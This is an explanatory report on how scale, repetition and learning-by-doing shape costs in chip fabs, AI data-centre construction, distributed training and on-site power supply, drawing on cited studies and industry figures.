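A wafer goes through some 5,000 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. A large fab starts about 70 wafers an hour, so engineers can test changes on a small scale despite the factory's size. They can change one machine's settings for a few batches, totaling a few dozen wafers, then compare the results and undo the change if it didn't help.

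Much of this work aims to raise the yield, which is the share of chips that function. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as many as 90% of a new type of chip may be defective at first, and that experience can bring this below 10%. The effect on cost is:

cost per working chip = cost of one wafer / (chips per wafer × yield)

If a wafer costs $30,000 and holds 110 chips, each working chip costs about $2,700 at a yield of 10% and $300 at 90%. At a learning rate of 20%, meaning that cost falls 20% with each doubling of output, this ninefold fall takes about ten doublings. Raising the yield from 90% to 100% would save only another 10%, so makers need a new generation of chips to keep cutting costs.

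*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that yields improve through deliberate work to raise them, not automatically as output grows. It also finds that some of what engineers learn applies only where they developed the process, so a company loses part of that knowledge when it moves the process elsewhere.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, tries to limit this loss by running its fabs as copies of one another. They share recipes, machine settings and yield-management methods, which should let engineers at one site pass a fix to the rest. TSMC says it now transfers technology between sites 20% faster than it did for 3-nanometre chips. It plans to start 2-nanometre production in five fab buildings within a year, and Tom's Hardware suggests that running them in parallel may speed up learning. If all the fabs share a mistake,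 engineers can correct it in the next batch of wafers.

Companies can also replace the machines in a fab a few at a time. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre capacity to 3 nanometres, and the newer process uses 85% to 90% of the same tools. ASML earned €8.2 billion in 2025 from servicing and upgrading customers' existing machines. By contrast, the owner of a nuclear plant can't get the next generation of reactor by replacing a tenth of the equipment.

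### Learning in memory chips

Irwin and Klenow made the first systematic study of how much chipmakers learn from one another. They used quarterly data on prices and shipments for seven generations of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, sold by 32 companies between 1974 and 1992. The companies' costs were secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares, using a model in which companies compete by choosing how much to produce.

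Irwin and Klenow estimated an average learning rate of 20% for memory chips. This is about the same as the typical rate for manufactured products, even though memory chips were improving far faster than most of them. The industry had long cited 28%, a figure based on data from 1964 to 1975.

A company learned about three times as much from making a chip as from a rival making one. Suppose a company has made 100 million chips and its rivals have made 900 million. If each rival chip counts as 0.3 of one of its own, the company's experience is equivalent to making 370 million chips, with nearly three-quarters of it coming from rivals. If the company then makes another 100 million chips while its rivals make none, its costs fall by about 7%, not 20%. Companies learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

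Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chips meaningfully helped production of the next in only two of the seven generations. The largest gains came from moving to new generations with more memory on each chip, so practice with existing chips can't explain most of the industry's progress.

Some of the estimates depend heavily on what else the analysis accounts for. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as experience, the average learning rate was still 18%, but the rate for one generation dropped from 18% to 1%. A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found less learning after accounting for each company selling several products. It also found that learning was fastest early in a product's life.

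More recent evidence covers other kinds of chips. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied orders that chip designers placed with outside manufacturers between 2004 and 2019. The estimated learning rate depended on whose experience they counted:

| Experience included | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's own output of the same technology | 4% |
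| Its output of other technologies as well | 12% |
| Output of the same technology in other countries as well | 22% |

Goldberg and colleagues prefer the last estimate. Manufacturers in countries that adopted a technology late started with low prices, which then fell slowly. A model that leaves out what they learned from the leaders captures only the slow fall. But the data identify each manufacturer's country, not the company. Temporary subsidies could also explain the low starting prices. Goldberg and colleagues also acknowledge that learning across borders may include general progress that doesn't come from practice, such as better machines from ASML.

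### Better chips, cheaper chips and more chips

Large factories may affect the quality, price and supply of chips differently. These are some recent and planned rates of growth:

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of Nvidia's leading AI chip | 80% | 2016 to 2025 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 49% | 2023 to 2025 |
| TSMC's capacity for its main type of advanced packaging | 80% | 2022 to 2027, partly planned |
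| TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity | 70% | Planned through 2028 |
| TSMC's combined 3- and 5-nanometre capacity | 25% | 2022 to 2027, partly planned |

The first two rows come from the research group Epoch AI. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, so a given amount of computing has become much cheaper.

The cost of a transistor may have stopped falling. Chip History's *Moore's Law 101* explains how it used to fall. If each generation fits twice as many transistors into the same area, a wafer can cost 40% more and each transistor still costs 30% less. A 2-nanometre wafer costs about 50% more than a 3-nanometre wafer but holds only 15% to 23% more transistors, so each transistor costs 22% to 30% more. Live in the Future dates the reversal to the much older 28-nanometre generation.

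AI chips can keep improving despite this because transistors are only part of what buyers pay for. Epoch AI estimates that the processor accounts for 13% to 14% of the cost of an AI chip's components. If its transistors became 30% more expensive, the total cost of the components would rise by only about 4%. Designers can also get more computing from each transistor.

Chip prices also depend on the seller's profits. Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 in Epoch AI's data, but this compares what Google pays its suppliers with what Nvidia charges its customers. All the performance figures are theoretical peaks, which chips don't reach in ordinary use.

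The 49% yearly gain doesn't require unusually fast learning. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that the total performance of AI chips sold since the start of 2023 grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.6-fold. That is a learning rate of about 21%, slightly below the rate for solar panels. The true rate is probably higher because the total leaves out chips sold before 2023, and the estimate covers only two years. Still, it suggests that AI computing got cheaper so quickly largely because sales grew so fast.

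Progress was also uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation. Such jumps are common in electronics. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined product records for 1.74 million components and studied 29 measures of performance in detail. In 78% of cases, a period of substantial improvement in the best products lasted only one year.

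Supply has been harder to expand. In May 2026, LaPedus described in *Foundryecosystem Report* acute shortages of 3-nanometre capacity and a shortfall in some kinds of advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one device. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* also reported a shortage of capacity for the most advanced chips.

High-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, has become the largest component cost in AI chips. Its share of component spending rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, the four main designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and this memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Memory makers also need large machines. SK hynix has ordered about 30 EUV machines for delivery over two years,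 or about 15 a year, almost a third of ASML's 2025 output.

The growth rates in the table suggest that factory size matters for supply. TSMC's packaging capacity is on course to grow 19-fold in five years, compared with threefold for its 3- and 5-nanometre capacity, which needs far more expensive fabs. The comparison isn't exact, because TSMC has also moved some of its investment to 2 nanometres. Even so, 70% a year is very fast for any industry, and TSMC has increased its pace of construction from four fab buildings a year to nine.

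The greater problem may be that a company has to commit billions of dollars years before it knows what demand will be. Construction of Samsung's Texas fab stalled in 2024 because the company lacked customers and had poor yields. Samsung now plans full production in 2027. A company building small factories could have opened one, fixed the yields and then built the next.

Expensive fabs also limit the number of producers. Thirty-two companies sold memory chips in Irwin and Klenow's data, whereas only TSMC, Samsung and Intel are now expanding production of 2-nanometre chips. Learning also helps concentrate production, because the company that makes the most chips gains the most experience. But a company can design chips without owning a fab. Epoch AI's price data include AI chips from six designers, including Google and Amazon.

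### Size, repetition and complexity

Unit size explains only part of how fast chips have improved. The line that Sweerts and colleagues fitted to energy technologies predicts a learning rate of about 22% for a product of a few watts, close to the 20% that Irwin and Klenow found within a generation of memory chips. But the learning rate for transistors over nearly four decades was 44%. Engineers achieved this by making transistors smaller, so that each wafer held more of them. Makers of solar panels can't do the same, because a panel has to cover a large area to catch sunlight.

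Repetition explains better than plant size how a $28 billion chip factory can improve quickly, because each batch of wafers can serve as a trial. A forecaster who looked only at plant size would expect the factory to improve as slowly as a nuclear plant.

Chips provide mixed evidence on whether design complexity slows improvement. Standard design tools let engineers at one company design a chip while engineers at another improve the manufacturing process, much as Baldwin and Clark's design rules let people work on modules separately. But the manufacturing steps depend heavily on one another. A High-NA machine, for example, prints finer patterns but needs thinner light-sensitive films, which make later steps harder. It also requires substantial changes to existing fab buildings. In McNerney and colleagues' model, such connections should slow improvement. Chipmakers have progressed quickly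 anyway, perhaps because they have thousands of steps in which to look for savings and make enough wafers to test each idea.

Chipmakers are more cautious when an improvement requires a large new machine. In July 2026, LaPedus reported in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that TSMC considers High-NA machines too expensive, and a rough calculation shows why. A standard EUV machine processes 195 wafers an hour and a High-NA machine 175. Printing a fine pattern in two passes on standard machines requires about $1.8 million of equipment for each wafer processed per hour, compared with $2.2 million for one pass on a High-NA machine.

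Intel has nevertheless begun using High-NA machines, and is the first company to ship high-volume processors made with them, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*. Intel uses the new machines only for selected layers of the chip and has also qualified standard machines to print the same layers, so it can test a $380 million machine in production without making the whole fab depend on it.

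## AI training clusters and the models they produce

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis holds about 440,000 AI chips. Using Sweerts and colleagues' line, a forecaster would predict a learning rate of 9% if the whole data centre counts as one unit, or 19% if each chip does.

A large site is made of units nested inside one another:

| Layer | Typical size | Repeated or made once |
|---|---|---|
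| Chip | 1 to 2 kilowatts, with its share of the server | Mass-produced |
| Rack | 100 kilowatts or more | Factory-built and repeated across sites |
| Hall | 25 to 60 megawatts | Repeated within a site, and increasingly across sites |
| Building | About 100 megawatts | Often repeated within a site |
| Campus | Up to about a gigawatt | Laid out once for its land |
| Grid connection | Up to a gigawatt or more | Designed once for its site |

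Most of the money spent on a training cluster goes on small units such as chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. An executive at the construction company Bechtel gave similar figures, about $35 billion for chips and $15 billion for engineering and construction, in a talk that Bermudez describes in *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center* (2026). If chips had a learning rate of 19% and everything else 9%, the learning rate for the whole cluster would start at about 16%, then fall gradually as chips got cheaper and buildings and power made up more of the cost.

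Bechtel executive Catherine Hunt Ryan argued that a gigawatt site is a single megaproject because early decisions about cooling and electrical load affect everything built later. But owners replace the computing hardware every four to six years, while the site and shell may last 30 to 40. One building can therefore house five or more generations of chips, provided its power and cooling can support them.

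A campus may also contain more than one machine. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, even if no network connects them. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2.

### Factory-made rooms and halls

Builders are moving much of the work on data centres into factories. The best public assessment is *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It distinguishes prefabrication, meaning any part made off site, from modular construction, in which complete rooms or blocks arrive ready to join together. This use of "modular" is looser than Baldwin and Clark's definition, because a factory-built room can still depend heavily on the rest of the site.

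The simplest product is a skid, a group of components on an open frame. A skid with walls and a roof is called a module, such as an electrical room. Some suppliers fit a small data centre into a shipping container, and others join several modules into a larger block. Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, makes complete units of about one megawatt. Vertiv, an equipment maker, sells power and cooling in 12.5-megawatt pods.

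Transport limits the size of these units. American trucks need special permits for loads wider than 102 inches or vehicles heavier than 80,000 pounds, and very wide loads can need an engineering review in every state they cross. One 500-kilowatt power module from Schneider, another equipment maker, weighs 50,000 pounds. Supplying a gigawatt would take about 2,000 of these modules, so a very large site can still give a factory a long production run.

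Suppliers advertise dramatic savings, but their figures often cover only part of the job:

| Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Up to 85% faster | Overhead power lines and rack enclosures |
| Vertiv | Up to 50% faster | Installing modules |
| Schneider | 60% faster, 13% lower first cost | Power and cooling |
| Flex | 30% faster | The whole project |
| SemiAnalysis | About 36% faster, 8% cheaper | Construction of a 50-megawatt building |

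The first four rows are the vendors' own claims. The figure for Flex, which makes electrical equipment, comes from a Facilities Dive article that Construction Dive also published. The last row is SemiAnalysis's estimate comparing a fully modular building with one built entirely on site. Bontigui and colleagues calculate that moving the mechanical and electrical work into factories cuts on-site labour from 12,000 hours per megawatt to 4,500.

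Modular construction barely shortens some stages. Groundworks still take about five months. Final testing takes three to eight months, and most of it has to happen on site because the grid supply, generators and batteries are connected only there. Permits add 12 to 13 months before construction. With permits included, modular construction shortens the project from roughly 30–35 months to 24–30, or by 14% to 20%.

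The effect on cost is smaller still. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that modular methods save $1.1 million per megawatt, mostly in labour, because a transformer costs the same wherever workers install it. Factories also add their own profit margin. The saving is about 2.5% of Epoch AI's figure of $44 million per megawatt for a complete data centre.

Bontigui and colleagues value each month of earlier opening at about $500,000 per megawatt, roughly the value the chips lose in a month. Opening a gigawatt site eight months sooner would therefore be worth $4 billion, nearly four times the saving in construction cost. But the owner gains nothing if the chips or the electricity arrive late. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites an average wait of four years for power in the United States.

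SemiAnalysis modelled its figures rather than measuring them, and several companies that sell or build modular data centres contributed to the analysis. Factory work is supposed to pass more than 95% of inspection points first time, compared with 60% to 70% for work done on site. But operators and contractors also told Bontigui and colleagues that modular systems had proved unreliable, which can mean sending a crew to the site after all. Speakers at an industry conference covered in Capacity's *Modular or monolithic?* (2026) raised the further risk that builders using standard designs may commit to one that suits last year's chips.

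Evidence from actual projects is thin. SynMax, a company that sells satellite data, reviewed 138 data centres due to open in 2025. Meta had the fastest project, but its 11 projects took longer on average than the industry's. SynMax concludes that the construction method matters more than the company building. The data suggest that the company isn't decisive, but differences in local power, permits or labour could also explain the wide spread among Meta's projects.

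### Measured construction times

Epoch AI dates construction from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The figures below come from its *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Huawei Horinger*, the last of which covers a site in Inner Mongolia. The figures are for IT power, the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling.

| Site | First computing after land clearing | Latest stage |
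|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 16 months |
| Stargate Abilene | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |
| Huawei Horinger | 42 MW after 20 months | 170 MW after 34 months |

The time for Colossus 2 overstates how fast its builders worked, because the site already had a building on it. The date for Abilene's last two buildings is an estimate, and the power figures are approximate. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI ranks New Carlisle, Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana, first at 1,037 megawatts, but says that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 is far smaller than that.

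Even so, these projects are very quick for their size. EDF's 900-megawatt reactors took more than five years each. Delays have also been modest, at about two to four months. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene to pass a gigawatt of total power, including cooling, in January, February and July 2026 respectively. New Carlisle passed it in March, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling, Colossus 2 passed it by June and Abilene around November.

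Abilene's eight similar buildings are a small test of learning by repetition, and they show little of it. Crusoe began building the first two in September 2024 and announced a year later that they were operating, though Epoch AI thinks the second wasn't fully ready until December 2025. Crusoe began the third and fourth in March 2025 and planned to finish them in a year. Epoch AI estimates that they opened in late May 2026, after about 14 months, but Cleanview reported that they were still offline in June.

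Construction nevertheless sped up because crews worked on several buildings at once. The first four buildings took two years from land clearing, and the other four followed in about five months. Epoch AI's cost estimates rise by the same $3.9 billion for every building, so they don't show whether the later ones were cheaper.

Separate buildings also make it easier to change plans, because a developer can pass on one building much more easily than part of a half-built reactor. When OpenAI cancelled an expansion at Abilene in March 2026, Microsoft took the capacity instead.

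At the frontier, however, companies are making the largest sites larger, which is how lumpy technologies usually grow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, bigger sites therefore account for about 70% of the growth in computing, and more computing per watt accounts for the rest.

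### Why training ties chips together

A company can use the same chips to train a new model or to serve users with a finished one. In the most common way of dividing up training, software repeats four steps:

1. Give each group of chips a copy of the model and a different batch of examples.
2. Have each group calculate how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
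3. Average the adjustments from all the groups.
4. Apply the average to every copy, then start the next batch.

No group can start the next batch until it receives the adjustments, so one slow connection or broken chip can delay all the groups. Failures are frequent at this scale. If each chip failed once a year, a cluster of 440,000 chips would have a failure about every 72 seconds.

Serving a model to users differs from training it because each request goes to one copy of the model, which may run on a single chip or a group of them. The copies don't need to exchange results, so a failure in one doesn't stop the others. A company can also put copies in different cities and add more as demand grows.

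A gigawatt site behaves like one large unit when a company uses all of it for one training run, and like many small units when the company uses it to serve users. Most sites probably fall in between, because owners can run several jobs at once and move chips from training to serving when a run ends.

### Training across several sites

Companies would have less need for gigawatt campuses if they could spread a training run over several sites without losing much efficiency. The obstacle is communication between sites. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years if the sites sent every adjustment over ordinary internet connections.

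Companies can lay much faster connections between their own sites. By 2025 Nvidia had trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at what it said was over 96% of the speed of a single site, Aigazine reports. Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion, according to the head of SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. It was unclear how much efficiency companies lost by splitting their runs, but the article cites their continued interest in giant sites as evidence that the loss was substantial.

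Sites can also communicate less often, each training its own copy of the model for many batches before sending one combined update. Exchanging updates every hundred batches instead of every batch cuts the data sent to about a hundredth. In a newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, sites don't have to wait for one another, so a site that fails delays only its own contribution.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) tested the method on a model with 5 billion parameters, and it matched the quality of standard training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds, 88% of the computing time still went to useful work. A larger test trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, joined by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a small fraction of what large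 data centres use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this test matched the results of training at a single site.

Both models are small, and the larger one has less than a twentieth of the parameters of Nvidia's model, so the results don't show how well the method works at the frontier. But they suggest that modularity depends partly on software, because the method makes each site less dependent on the others without changing the chips or buildings.

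Suppliers now sell clusters that span multiple sites. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart into one cluster. Meta's engineers treat connections between sites as a third kind of network, alongside those within racks and within sites (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026, *OCP Summit 2026*). *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are all working on links between sites because single sites are running short of power and cooling.

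A rough calculation shows why a company might accept some loss of speed to split a training run across sites. At $500,000 per megawatt each month, a gigawatt of chips loses $500 million of its value in a month. A 4% loss of speed wastes $20 million of that, or $240 million over a year. Waiting a month for a single large site, with the chips already bought, would waste the full $500 million. But a 20% or 30% loss of speed over a year would waste more than the month's wait, and the company would also have to pay for the fibre.

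In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025), Epoch AI outlined a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites, but expected companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Companies' plans still fit that forecast. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

### One expensive run, many cheap copies

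A frontier training run is itself a large project. Using a gigawatt of chips for three months consumes about $1.5 billion of their value, not counting the cost of electricity, buildings, researchers and failed experiments. Perhaps few runs occupy a whole site that size for that long, so this figure is closer to an upper limit for today's largest sites than an estimate for a typical model.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If that continued and the performance per dollar of AI chips kept rising at its recent rate of 49% a year, the chip cost of the largest training runs would rise about 2.8-fold a year.

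Copying the finished model costs almost nothing, since it is a file. Using a copy still takes chips and electricity. If a run costs *F*, the model answers *N* requests and each answer costs *c* to compute, the average cost of an answer is:

F/N + c

If *F* is $1.5 billion, training adds $1.50 to the cost of each answer when the model produces a billion answers, and 0.15 cents when it produces a trillion. A nuclear plant also spreads a large fixed cost over its output, but that output is limited by the plant's capacity, while a model's owner can run more copies as long as chips are available.

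Engineers can also experiment more easily when training a model than when building a plant. They can try an idea on a small model before spending a billion dollars on a large one, and if a large run fails, they still have the chips. A cluster can host many runs during its life, so a company doesn't need a new site for each attempt.

New model versions therefore appear much faster than new sites. In late September 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi) named Kimi K3 among the latest releases from China. By December 3, a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the leading model of its kind. Such updates may involve only further training of an existing model, so the interval is weak evidence of how often companies can afford to train one from scratch.

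The price of a given level of ability can fall because chips improve or because developers build smaller models that do the same work. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, better chips alone would lower the computing cost of an unchanged model by about a third each year.

Competition may matter even more. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that cloud companies earn $12 million to $15 million a year per megawatt by renting out AI computing, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn more than $50 million per megawatt by selling access to their models. Customers pay the developers three to four times the rental price of the computing. If anyone could run an equally good and efficient model, competition could cut the price of access by 70% or more even if chips didn't improve.

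Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the parameters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated how far these models trail the best publicly available closed models on benchmark scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The comparison leaves out models that companies have trained but not released, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best models overall.

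### Horinger and Colossus 2

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and Colossus 2 about 1.1 million, where one H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Horinger's actual capacity could be from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 13% of Colossus 2's.

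The gap exists because Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much power for computing and gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each watt. If Huawei expanded Horinger to the same power without changing its mix of chips, the site would still have about 40% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

Slow construction doesn't seem to be the main cause. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years each, while the first at Abilene took roughly 16 months, but Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders can complete 100 megawatts in 12 months. They count over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a much narrower gap than between the two sites.

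Chips are scarcer. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing capacity as Nvidia, largely because American export controls limit its access to manufacturing equipment. By August 2026, Horinger had used an estimated 11% of all the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold, so Huawei couldn't have filled many more sites like it. Newer chips may ease the shortage. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans a site with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

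The size of a country's largest site is a poor guide to how far behind its models are. Horinger's capacity in August 2026 was about equal to the world record in August 2024, which puts China's large sites about two years behind, but China's best open-weight model was only about three months behind. Chinese developers may make up the difference by training more efficiently, using foreign chips, or learning from the outputs of leading models. Benchmark scores may also understate the gap between models.

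The pace of progress at the frontier depends on whichever of the building, power and chips is ready last, although better training methods can get more from existing sites in the meantime. Once a developer releases a model's parameters, others can copy it within hours, and the supply of chips to run it then limits how widely it is used. Those chips don't have to be in one place. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has 345 million monthly users, although China has no site close to the size of Colossus 2.

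## Small power sources for AI data centres

Electricity is now often the last thing to arrive at a new AI site. Connecting a data centre to the grid in northern Virginia takes as long as seven years, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes utilities that offer 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because they can't get transformers and circuit breakers sooner.

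A developer could build a conventional gas power plant instead, but the wait for large turbines is about as long. Delivery now takes five years, a Mitsubishi Power executive said in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). GE Vernova, another turbine maker, had 53 gigawatts of orders and 63 gigawatts of reservations in July 2026, Turbomachinery International (2026) reports. It would need almost six years to fill them at its planned output of 20 gigawatts a year. Jaffe (2026) reports that the company is now scheduling deliveries for 2031. Siemens Energy has no free slots until fiscal 2028, and its customers pay extra for faster delivery, according to S&P Global.

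Waiting for a grid connection costs an AI data centre far more than electricity does. A data centre that rents out AI computing can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). An off-grid power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing, or $5 million per megawatt, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). A year's revenue would therefore pay for the plant twice over, before other costs. Many developers now generate their own power on site, often until a grid connection is ready.

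### Small turbines and engines

Most on-site plants burn natural gas in machines far smaller than a utility's 400-megawatt turbines. Pandey and colleagues gave these figures in December 2025:

| Machine | Size of one unit | Delivery time | Total cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | $1,500–$1,800 |
| Aeroderivative turbine (an adapted jet engine) | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | $1,700–$2,000 |
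| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | $1,700–$2,000 |

Crews can install an aeroderivative turbine in two to four weeks, while the larger engines can take ten months. But by September 2026 turbine makers had no free slots until after 2030, and Holbrook and colleagues found that new orders were shifting to engines. One buyer took over another company's place in the turbine queue, paying 46% more than the original price once all costs were included.

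Small gas plants produce expensive electricity. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models plants in eastern Colorado and finds costs of $250 to $300 per megawatt-hour for plants of 10 to 20 megawatts, in 2022 dollars. Electricity from larger plants costs up to $150 less per megawatt-hour. Even a large on-site plant may cost more than the grid. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) estimates that a combined-cycle plant, which also uses the turbine's exhaust heat, generates power for $47 per megawatt-hour, but that supplying a complete site costs about $114, compared with $92 from the grid.

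Small turbines usually lack the second stage of a combined-cycle plant. With that stage, a plant gets 50% to 80% more electricity from the same gas, so a turbine without it emits 50% to 80% more carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, made on-site power famous in 2024. It brought gas generators to Memphis on trucks and had the first chips at its Colossus site running in about four months. By mid-2026, Colossus 1 and 2 had 1,498 megawatts of gas turbines in operation, according to Thomas.

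Those turbines have led to a long dispute over permits. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but its power plant is just across the border in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let "temporary" turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over 27 of them. According to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center*, the NAACP alleges that the turbines could emit illegal amounts of smog-forming nitrogen oxides, as well as fine particles and formaldehyde. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, says unpermitted turbines were running nearly two weeks after the federal Environmental Protection Agency ruled that they needed permits.

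On March 10, 2026, Mississippi approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines. The NAACP (2026) called the decision reckless, and opponents appealed it a month later, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI's personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026). In September, the state's exemption for the earlier turbines was still being challenged in federal court.

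### Fuel cells

A solid-oxide fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas without burning it. Oxygen ions pass through a ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from the gas, producing electricity, water and carbon dioxide. Bloom Energy, an American company with nearly all the data-centre orders, builds stacks of about 1 kilowatt into 65-kilowatt modules, and the modules into 325-kilowatt generators that take weeks to install.

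The fuel cells are about as efficient as a large combined-cycle plant, but they cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, and each stack lasts only five or six years. Suppose a buyer spreads the cost over ten years at 8% interest, runs the equipment 8,000 hours a year and pays $4 per million BTU for gas. Capital and fuel then come to about $91 per megawatt-hour for fuel cells and $77 for a simple turbine. Fuel cells become cheaper when gas costs more than about $7 per million BTU. These rough estimates leave out maintenance, which has historically cost more for fuel cells.

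Oracle has agreed to take up to 2.8 gigawatts of Bloom's fuel cells, and Google plans to use 900 megawatts in Wyoming. Nebius, a cloud company, signed a ten-year agreement for 328 megawatts, worth up to $2.6 billion in service fees. By comparison, the largest solid-oxide plants operating at the end of 2025 produced only tens of megawatts.

Most of Oracle's fuel cells are for Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt plant in New Mexico for a data centre that OpenAI will use. The developer first proposed two gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level that triggers a full federal review. After about 7,155 public comments, it withdrew the plan and switched to fuel cells, which should emit about 37 tons.

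The switch didn't end the delays, because the plant still depended on one permit and one gas pipeline, even though it was made of thousands of small units. In August 2026 the state's supreme court halted the permit proceedings, and on September 1 it refused to let them resume. The pipeline also missed its August deadline and had no approved route.

### Solar power with batteries and gas backup

Solar panels need neither a pipeline nor an air permit. In December 2024, five researchers from Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids published a study of off-grid solar power for AI data centres. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) credits the study with popularizing the idea. The researchers simulated thousands of combinations of solar panels, batteries and backup gas generators to find designs that could supply a data centre with flexible reliability needs at an acceptable price.

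The researchers summarized their results in North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*. A system that got 44% of its energy from the sun cost about the same as one that used only gas. A system that got 90% from the sun cost $23 more per megawatt-hour, or about $50 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. The researchers thought developers could finish a project in 12 to 18 months if approvals went smoothly, and found room in the American Southwest for more than 1,200 gigawatts of data centres powered this way.

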